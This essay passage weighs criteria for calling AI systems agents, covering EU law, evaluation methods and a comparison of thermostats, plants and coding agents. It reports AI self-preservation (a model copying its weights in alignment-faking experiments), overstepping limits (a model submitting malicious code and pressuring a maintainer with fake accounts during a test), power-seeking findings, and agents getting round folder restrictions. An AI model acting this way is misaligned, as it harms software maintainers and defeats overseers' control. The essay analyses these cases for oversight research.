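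This distinction is hard to apply. Ferreira says that a system doesn't appraise anything merely because stored material has been added to its input. But many assistants remember things this way, using software that looks up notes from earlier conversations and adds them to the text the language model receives. Ferreira answers that the memory has to influence behaviour, for instance by changing what the assistant mentions or postpones. That is reasonable, but it means that a list of a product's components can't show whether the product is an agent. Ferreira also leaves open how to score such borderline cases reliably.

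Ferreira distinguishes acting for somebody else from being an agent. A thermostat does a small job on behalf of the person who sets it, but that doesn't make it an agent. The coding agent is a *delegated* agent because a person has authorised it to do a task and can withdraw the authorisation. The game-playing program is *autonomous* because it isn't acting for anyone, even though its owner can shut it down. "Autonomous" here doesn't mean more capable or harder to control.

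### The argument that AI systems are only tools

In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) argues that existing AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense. For Rehak, agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. AI systems get their purposes from people. Any variation in their answers comes from randomness that developers built in, and manufacturers adjust systems that don't work properly, as they would any other product.

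Requiring a conscious decision sets the standard for minimal agency much too high. The point about purposes is stronger, and resembles the earlier contrast between a plant and a water wheel. But a courier who delivers a parcel for a customer is still acting. Rehak could reply that the courier took the job for reasons of their own, such as needing the money, and that a coding agent has no such reasons. That may mean the coding agent's goals aren't its own, but it doesn't follow that the agent does nothing when it edits a file.

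Rehak also says that AI systems contain no internal representations. Sekatskaya (2026) disputes this in *Against Coercion*, citing research that found states inside language models that play much the same role in producing output as human concepts do. Rehak's claim that language models are domain-specific, like chess programs, also looks out of date now that one model can repair software and plan a holiday.

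Sekatskaya says that the tool view is still mainstream in AI safety work, but thinks it is wrong. A lift is safe because of how engineers built it, whereas a language model has to interpret a safety instruction in order to follow it. Sekatskaya argues that current reasoning models are "emergent agents" because they respond to reasons to some degree and try to preserve themselves.

The main evidence for self-preservation comes from experiments that Greenblatt and colleagues published in 2024. In one setting, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to another location 35–80% of the time, but only 0.5% of the time when it had no information about a new training objective. Its behaviour therefore depended on what it had read about its training, and it is hard to imagine a lift's behaviour depending on such information. But the model's written reasoning was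 about keeping its values, which isn't quite the same as wanting to survive.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defends AI agency on different grounds. It uses Dennett's criterion to argue that there is good evidence that a system really is an agent if talk of goals is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what it does.

Rehak's main practical worry is that calling AI systems agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities responsible for them. The worry is fair, but one can hold companies responsible without denying that their systems act. For example, a dog's owner may have to pay when the dog bites someone.

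### European law has no separate category for agents

The European Union's AI Act doesn't define "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, explain that legislators left the word out so they wouldn't have to keep revising the law as designs changed. The Act instead regulates "AI systems", which infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence their surroundings. Such a system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the definition can include a system that never changes after release.

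A coding agent meets this definition, and a spam filter that has learned its rules from examples most likely does too. An ordinary thermostat probably doesn't, because it infers nothing. The definition therefore separates AI systems from simpler machines but doesn't distinguish tools from agents.

The Act gives more weight to what a system is used for. Nannini and colleagues say an agent that screens job applications is high-risk because it affects people's access to work. A simpler program that only ranked the applications would probably be high-risk too. The Act usually imposes lighter duties for a coding agent, even though such an agent may work alone for much longer.

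As of early 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, had published no guidance specifically about agents. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the European Data Protection Supervisor and a Commission report for describing agentic AI as a system that coordinates several agents. Under that description, a coding agent working alone wouldn't be agentic, however much it did without supervision. The criticism seems right, since two chatbots that can only message each other are less able to affect the world than one program that can run code.

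### What depends on the label

People test a system differently depending on whether they label it a tool or an agent. Engineers can test a spam filter by running it on emails that people have already sorted and counting the mistakes. Testing an agent requires an environment in which it can act. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out multi-step attacks on simulated computer networks, and has a benchmark for whether an agent can break out of a closed test environment. It has also found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a test with a low limit may underestimate their abilities.

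The label also affects what access a system should have. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), an agentic system, unlike an ordinary chatbot, has direct access to tools such as files, browsers and outside services, so it can take an action instead of only describing one. Some agentic systems propose each action for a person to approve, while others run continuously unless a person intervenes.

Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing access limits outside the language model. For example, a company could give a coding agent an account that can't delete customer records, instead of only telling the agent not to delete them. The agent then can't use that account to delete records, even if the model misinterprets or doesn't follow an instruction.

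AISI (2026) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had wide access during a test in July, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, that the usual cyber safeguards were off, and that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

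Cases like this also raise the question of who is responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes two options from the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh. Lawmakers could tie every agent to a legally responsible human, or they could make the agent a legal person with its own assets, from which a court could order it to pay damages. The first option seems simpler for a coding agent, which already has a provider and a user. The second would help victims only if the agent had enough money, and companies might use it to limit their own liability.

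An EU code of practice requires companies that sign it to divide responsibility internally for the risks of the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must decide who oversees the risks, who owns them, who provides support and monitoring, and who gives assurance that the process works. The commitment applies to the company that provides the model, whether customers use it in a tool or in an agent.

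What regulators can do about an accident during testing is less clear. The EU has been able to demand access to the most advanced models since 2 August 2026, but Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit has only 36 staff. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that experts disagree about how far the new powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act is mostly about products on the market. The Commission says that companies' duties to manage serious risks begin when they start the main training run.

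Soares cites the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who points out that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. With AI, it is unclear whether a company need only show that it didn't want the accident, or whether a regulator should examine what it did to prevent one. Examining the company's precautions seems better for agentic systems, because a company that gives a system many tools and little supervision can expect it to do some things nobody planned.

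### One model in two products

Suppose a company uses the same language model in its spam filter and its coding agent. In the filter, the model only returns a score for each message. In the coding agent, a surrounding program carries out each step the model chooses and returns the result to the model. The filter is a narrow AI tool and the coding agent is an agentic system, even though both use the same model.

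*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an AI agent as a "wrapper" around a language model. The model recommends what to do, and the wrapper accepts the recommendation and activates the tools. Classification should therefore apply to the deployed system, including the model's instructions, memory, tools and permissions, and any arrangements for human supervision.

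The EU AI Act makes a similar separation. Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds an agent on another company's general-purpose model, the Act treats the model and the agent separately and attaches different duties to each. The business that uses the agent may also have duties. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents that researchers first published in 2025, likewise lists deployed systems and not just the models they run on.

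The model still matters, because its tendencies can carry over from one product to another. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulations. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent problems in models from other companies. A spam filter built on such a model might have the same tendencies, but it could do little with them if it could only produce a score. Evaluators therefore need to know both what a model tends to do and what each product allows it to do.

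Even a product's name may not identify a system precisely enough to classify it. Wissuchek and Zschech give GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, as an example of an agentic system, and contrast it with an analytical tool that runs only when a person starts it. When Copilot suggests a line of code and waits for the programmer to accept it, it has very little freedom on the scale in *The Law of Stop*. It has much more freedom when it edits several files and runs the tests itself. A user can also turn a chatbot into an agentic system, without changing the model, by connecting it to their email and letting it send replies. A safety assessment should therefore specify the settings, tools and permissions it covers, and should be repeated when any of these change.

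## What each criterion says about thermostats, plants and AI systems

Whether a system meets a criterion can depend on its settings, so each row of the table below describes one version. The thermostat is an ordinary on/off model. The spam filter's parameters stay fixed once training ends. The game-playing program learned go by playing against itself, searches ahead before each move, and has stopped learning. The recommender suggests videos and keeps updating based on what people click. The chatbot has no tools and no memory between conversations. The coding agent works for hours on a company's files, and its language model's weights don't change while it works.

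An "unborrowed" representation is about something whether or not people interpret it. "Disputed" means the answer depends on how one reads the criterion or on contested evidence.

| | Evaluated selection between options | Learning during use | Several routes to one end | Self-maintenance | Unborrowed representation | Agent model predicts better | Behaviour changes when its effects change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
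| Thermostat | Disputed | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Disputed | No | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Pea plant | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Untested |
| Spam filter | Disputed | No | No | No | Disputed | No | No |
| Game-playing program | Yes | No | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Recommender | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
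| Chatbot without tools | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Coding agent | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

Three tests help to judge a criterion. Does it distinguish between any of the cases? Can someone apply it without first settling the philosophical questions? Does it track what matters for oversight, such as how much a system can affect, how long it works unsupervised and whether it gets round obstacles? A criterion could fail the third test and still be right about agency, but it would be of little use to a regulator.

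### Selection, learning and alternative routes

The thermostat and the spam filter both compare a number with a threshold. This counts as evaluating options only if the standard is allowed to come from outside the system. *E. coli* compares present conditions with those of the recent past, but never compares one direction with another. Each of a pea plant's roots may respond only to the soil around it. A chatbot can write out two options and recommend one, but the written comparison may not have produced the recommendation.

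If a threshold is enough for selection, nearly every case passes. Requiring the options to affect each other is stricter but still testable, and it divides the cases better. But the go program easily passes this stricter test, and the worst it can do is lose a game, so selection is a poor guide to how much oversight a system needs.

Learning also distinguishes the cases, and experimenters know which controls to use when testing for it. The finding that peas learn by association failed to replicate, and priming is learning only in a loose sense. The chatbot and the coding agent use information from earlier in a conversation or task, but lose it afterwards unless it is saved. Learning matters less for oversight than one might expect, because a coding agent that learned nothing permanent could still quickly do more damage than a recommender that learns continuously.

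The criterion of several routes is easier to apply. Only the bacterium is disputed, because it reaches food by many paths but has one method of finding them. A pea plant short of nitrogen can grow more root in a rich patch of soil, or host bacteria that take nitrogen from the air. The go program can win in many ways, the recommender tries other videos when people ignore its first suggestions, and the chatbot can try a different explanation if its first one fails.

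An experimenter can test whether a system gets round obstacles by blocking one route and watching what happens, which requires no theory of mind. The test doesn't measure how much the system can affect, because a Go program's many routes all stay on the board, and a thermostat with three heaters would pass too.

Regulators may prefer a scale to a yes-or-no answer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale from Chiappetta and Mahari. For persistence, a system scores 0 if it abandons tasks immediately, 1 if it keeps going for two or three steps, and 3 if it maintains long-term plans despite mild disturbances. For the coding agent, this seems more useful than a "yes" because it also shows how long the agent can work.

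### Self-maintenance and representation

Self-maintenance neatly separates the living things in the table from the non-living ones. Biologists can test for it by checking which processes depend on which, except in hard cases such as an oak and its fungi. But it does badly on the third question, because a bacterium in a dish meets the criterion and a program that could delete a hospital's records does not.

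The coding agent's cell is disputed because Sekatskaya thinks current models try to preserve themselves. However, resisting shutdown is different from self-maintenance. By the definition used for organisms, the answer is "no", because a program that copied its weights to another computer would still depend on people for electricity and working chips.

Self-preservation still matters for oversight, because it could make a system harder to stop. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports tests of seven leading models on system administration tasks. A language model acting as judge found power-seeking, which included self-preservation and acquiring resources, in 1.82% of tasks. When the researchers told models to pursue such goals, the behaviour was easy to detect, so the low figure is probably not due to a test that can't detect power-seeking at all. A model that hid its aims well could still have gone undetected.

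Almost every entry in the representation column is disputed. Except for the thermostat, the answer depends on whether a history of natural selection or training can give a state a meaning of its own. Someone who thinks it can may answer "yes" even for the spam filter, while a person who requires concepts may answer "no" for everything in the table.

Evidence from inside language models narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes to a goal square. They trained separate networks to decode how the model represented each square from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps were correct for roughly 70% of squares and placed the model and its goal near their true positions.

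The mistakes are more revealing. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the reconstructed map, as one would expect if the model had a mistaken picture of the maze and acted sensibly on it. But the model's moves didn't change when Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity in one layer at a time. They had to alter all the layers together, so they haven't shown that the model uses the particular states they read the map from.

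A sceptic could also reply that the model's meanings come secondhand from the human text it was trained on. More maze experiments wouldn't answer that objection. So this criterion fails the second question, although a reconstructed map could still help overseers predict a system's errors.

### When a command starts deleting files

The changed-effects test is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose a company changes its email system so that everything the spam filter moves to "junk" appears at the top of every employee's inbox. The filter would keep moving fraudulent messages to junk, because its scores depend only on the messages. An email announcing the change wouldn't alter this, because the filter would only score it like any other message.

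The filter fails the test on its own, but the filter and its engineers together would pass, because the engineers would soon notice and rewire it. A thermostat and its designers also pass together.

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a program and regularly runs a command that deletes temporary files. Someone changes the command to delete the program's source files too. The agent runs it, the next test fails, and the agent finds that files are missing. To meet the criterion, the agent must trace the loss to the command, stop using it, and finish the repair another way, perhaps after restoring the files from a backup.

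Experimenters should run an identical copy of the agent with the original command. If that copy also stops using the command, the deletions weren't the reason. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) recommends this kind of comparison for machines because the copies differ only in what has happened to them. Plant scientists can clone a plant, but two cuttings are never in exactly the same state.

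A further experiment would show what the agent is adapting *for*. The altered command could delete files that another team needs but the repair doesn't. An agent that avoids the command only when the deletions interfere with its own task passes the test, but nobody should trust it with other people's files. Even a careful agent may learn what the command does only by running it, so backups and limits on access are still necessary for an agent that passes.

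The bacterium probably fails, because nothing in its known signalling pathway would reverse its response to food if following food became harmful. Nobody has run the altered-pot experiment on the pea. The chatbot's entry is disputed because the chatbot learns about the effects of its answers only from what the user writes next. If a user reports that its instructions crashed a computer, the chatbot will probably suggest something else, but it is hard to say whether the chatbot is adapting to an effect or just answering a new message.

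### Changing through training and changing within a task

The go program is one of the best planners in the table, but it fails the test because it changes only when someone retrains it or edits the rules it uses to search ahead. If the organisers of a tournament announced that the player with *less* territory now wins, the program would keep taking territory until someone did one of these things.

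A coding agent's weights also stay fixed during a task, but the text it works from grows to include the results of its own commands. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish a change that exists only in this text, and disappears in a fresh conversation, from a lasting change in the weights. If someone restarted the coding agent without any notes after it had run a dangerous command, it would probably run the command again. If it had saved a warning in a file that it reads every time it starts, it could avoid the command even though its weights were the same.

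The changed-effects test requires only that the agent act differently when the command deletes source files than when it doesn't. The agent can meet this requirement even though one could describe it, or a person, as following a single fixed rule that takes in everything that has happened so far.

The recommender changes through training, so the "yes" applies to the recommender and its updating process together. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the system estimates future clicks from how people reacted to past recommendations, its choices also depend on how recommendations change people's opinions. It could then steer people towards views that make their clicks easier to predict, although nobody gave it that aim. To oversee such a system, people have to check its updates, whereas with a coding agent they have to watch individual tasks.

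*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on AI agents that are similar to the changed-effects test. The researchers started with computer tasks that an agent could already do. They found something each solution relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and changed it without telling the agent. They left the instructions and scoring the same, and kept only altered tasks that an agent had managed to solve.

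On 140 such pairs of tasks, the success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 78.6% to 29.4% for GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model. Part of each drop may be because the altered tasks were harder. But when the researchers told agents what had changed, without saying what to do about it, the agents recovered a substantial part of the loss, so working out what had gone wrong was a large part of the difficulty. The weaker agents often repeated an approach that had failed and then gave up.

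One of Singh and colleagues' examples of successful adaptation is an agent that restores its write access after a folder becomes read-only. In a real company, someone might have made the folder read-only on purpose. Passing this test takes the same ability as getting round a restriction, so a "yes" in the last column is a reason for closer oversight.

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave commands meaningless names, so agents had to find out what each one did by trying it. Between tasks, some names swapped functions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 episodes with or without the swaps, but the swaps lowered the average completion rate for 15 models from 32% to 23%. Agents mostly tried one command after another, even when they could have worked out the new arrangement from what they already knew. When the researchers combined the swaps with random failures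 and strict time limits, Claude Sonnet 5 completed no episodes.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. Agents handled scheduling requests with three interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which worked at any time. At certain points in a session, Ye switched which group worked without telling the agents, and also ran a branch of the same session without the switch. After a switch to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of requests, compared with 98% without a switch. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 39%, compared with 80%.

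GPT-5.5 often managed this by calling several groups at once, which is more like hedging than finding the group that works. Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever group had worked last and to switch after a failure. This raised GPT-5.5's score for keeping to the working group from 0.14 to 0.86 but barely helped Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The result of a changed-effects test therefore depends on an agent's instructions as well as its model.

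Experience within a session can also make an agent less careful. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that agents with a record of earlier tasks in a simulated world looked around less on later ones, and warns that although this saves time, agents may also skip checks that a new task needs. For example, a coding agent that has safely run a command 50 times may be less likely to check what the command does now.

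The changed-effects test does well on the first two questions. It divides the cases, and experimenters can run it without agreeing on what a mind is, provided they agree on which effects to change. For the third question, it provides good evidence about resistance to obstacles but must be combined with information about a system's access and how long it runs.

### How goal-directed language models are

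The remaining criterion is whether treating a system as an agent predicts its behavior better than a mechanical description does. Saying that the spam filter "wants" to move spam to the junk folder predicts no more than saying that it moves spam there. A few simple rules may predict the behavior of the bacterium and the pea about as well as a goal does. A recommender can be described as wanting clicks or as showing what similar people clicked, and the better description may vary from one design to another. A chatbot may be trying to help or just continuing the text in a likely way, although the second description gives little indication of which continuation is likely.

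MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned a version of this criterion into a number. Imagine a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model of a mouse that wants cheese but makes mistakes gives each correct move a probability of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.2. A model of a mouse that moves at random gives every move 0.5. The score is the difference between the average logarithms of these probabilities:

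0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. In a simulated world with a cliff, a program's score fell as the researchers made its moves more random. It also fell as they made its assigned goal easier to reach, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it.

However, an ideal thermostat that always chose correctly whether to heat would also score 0.69 per choice. The measure compares a goal with pure chance, whereas the agents-and-devices calculation compares it with mechanical rules, so a high score doesn't show whether a system is an agent or just a good device. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the result depends on the chosen outcome. Any system without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards producing the exact output it produces, so measuring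 a language model against its own text wouldn't be very informative. For a coding agent, a better choice would be an outcome outside the text, such as whether the program works.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked a different question, which is how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their measure is:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

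In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained some error. The researchers separately tested how well the model estimated the height of one block when that was its only task, and used the result to simulate how tall a tower it could build. To use invented numbers, if random towers average 15 cm, the model could average 17 cm, and it actually averages 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

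Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, and all of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property of each model.

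These models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length because those models often made up the results of their own actions. They also acknowledge that training may give a model competing aims, such as keeping its answers short. A low score would then mean weak commitment to the assigned goal rather than a lack of goals. A thermostat would presumably get full marks here too, since it always does everything it can. Both measures are more useful for comparing systems that people already have reason to call agents than for deciding which systems are agents.

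Arghal and colleagues tested competing attractions more directly. When GPT-OSS-20B needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model has learned from text about games that keys are worth having. If so, the key would mislead the model as the dark board might mislead a *Monstera* seedling.

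In all these experiments, someone else set the goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a game in which players choose which kind of sea animal to try to fill a net with. People tend to stick with their choice long after another has become better. Most language models differed from the human average in how strongly they did this, so how long people persist doesn't reliably predict when a model will abandon a goal.

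The prediction criterion does moderately well on the three questions. It divides the cases, and two people who agree on which goals and mechanical rules to compare can agree on the result. A system that is predictable from its goal will often get around obstacles too, but a Go program is as predictable from its goal as a coding agent and needs far less supervision.

### Why plants may be a poor guide to AI

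Unlike AI agents, plants maintain themselves and plan little, if at all. In the table, the pea and the coding agent share only one clear "yes", for having several routes to one end, and a thermostat with three heaters would also get that "yes". A pea starts growing without instructions, whereas most current AI agents, as Ferreira observes, act only after a request or other outside prompt. Results about peas don't help predict whether a coding agent will delete a database, so anyone who wants to know should test the coding agent.

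The evidence for agency also has different weaknesses in plants and language models. The usual worry about a plant is that it follows a fixed rule supplied by evolution, while a language model's training text already describes how an agent would behave. Schulz and Scheuber make this point about psychiatric research, where a rat that stops trying to escape shocks can't be copying a description of helplessness, but a language model has been trained on many. By the same reasoning, a root that kept trying new ways round an obstacle would be impressive partly because it couldn't be imitating anyone. A chatbot that says it will never give up may only be writing what determined characters say.

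A defender of the comparison can reply that plants are useful because of this mismatch. Self-maintenance, learning, planning and pursuing goals occur together in people and dogs, so studying those agents can't reveal which features depend on which. Plants maintain themselves without much planning, the go program plans without adapting to changed effects, and the recommender learns without maintaining itself. Because these features can occur separately, a coding agent's plans are not evidence that it will resist being shut down, nor is its lack of a body to keep alive evidence that it will stop at obstacles.

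Studying plants can't tell us what AI systems will do, so the objection is right on that point. But the reply is also correct that a criterion shouldn't combine features that can occur separately, which is a strong reason to assess planning, persistence and self-preservation one at a time. Plant scientists learned to demand controls that separate a cue from its benefit and compare a changed system with an unchanged one, and AI experiments need the same controls.

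Planning and self-maintenance can occur separately, but a future system could combine them. A coding agent that had to earn the money for its own servers would plan and also do something closer to self-maintenance, and the behaviour of today's coding agents might be a poor guide to how it would act.
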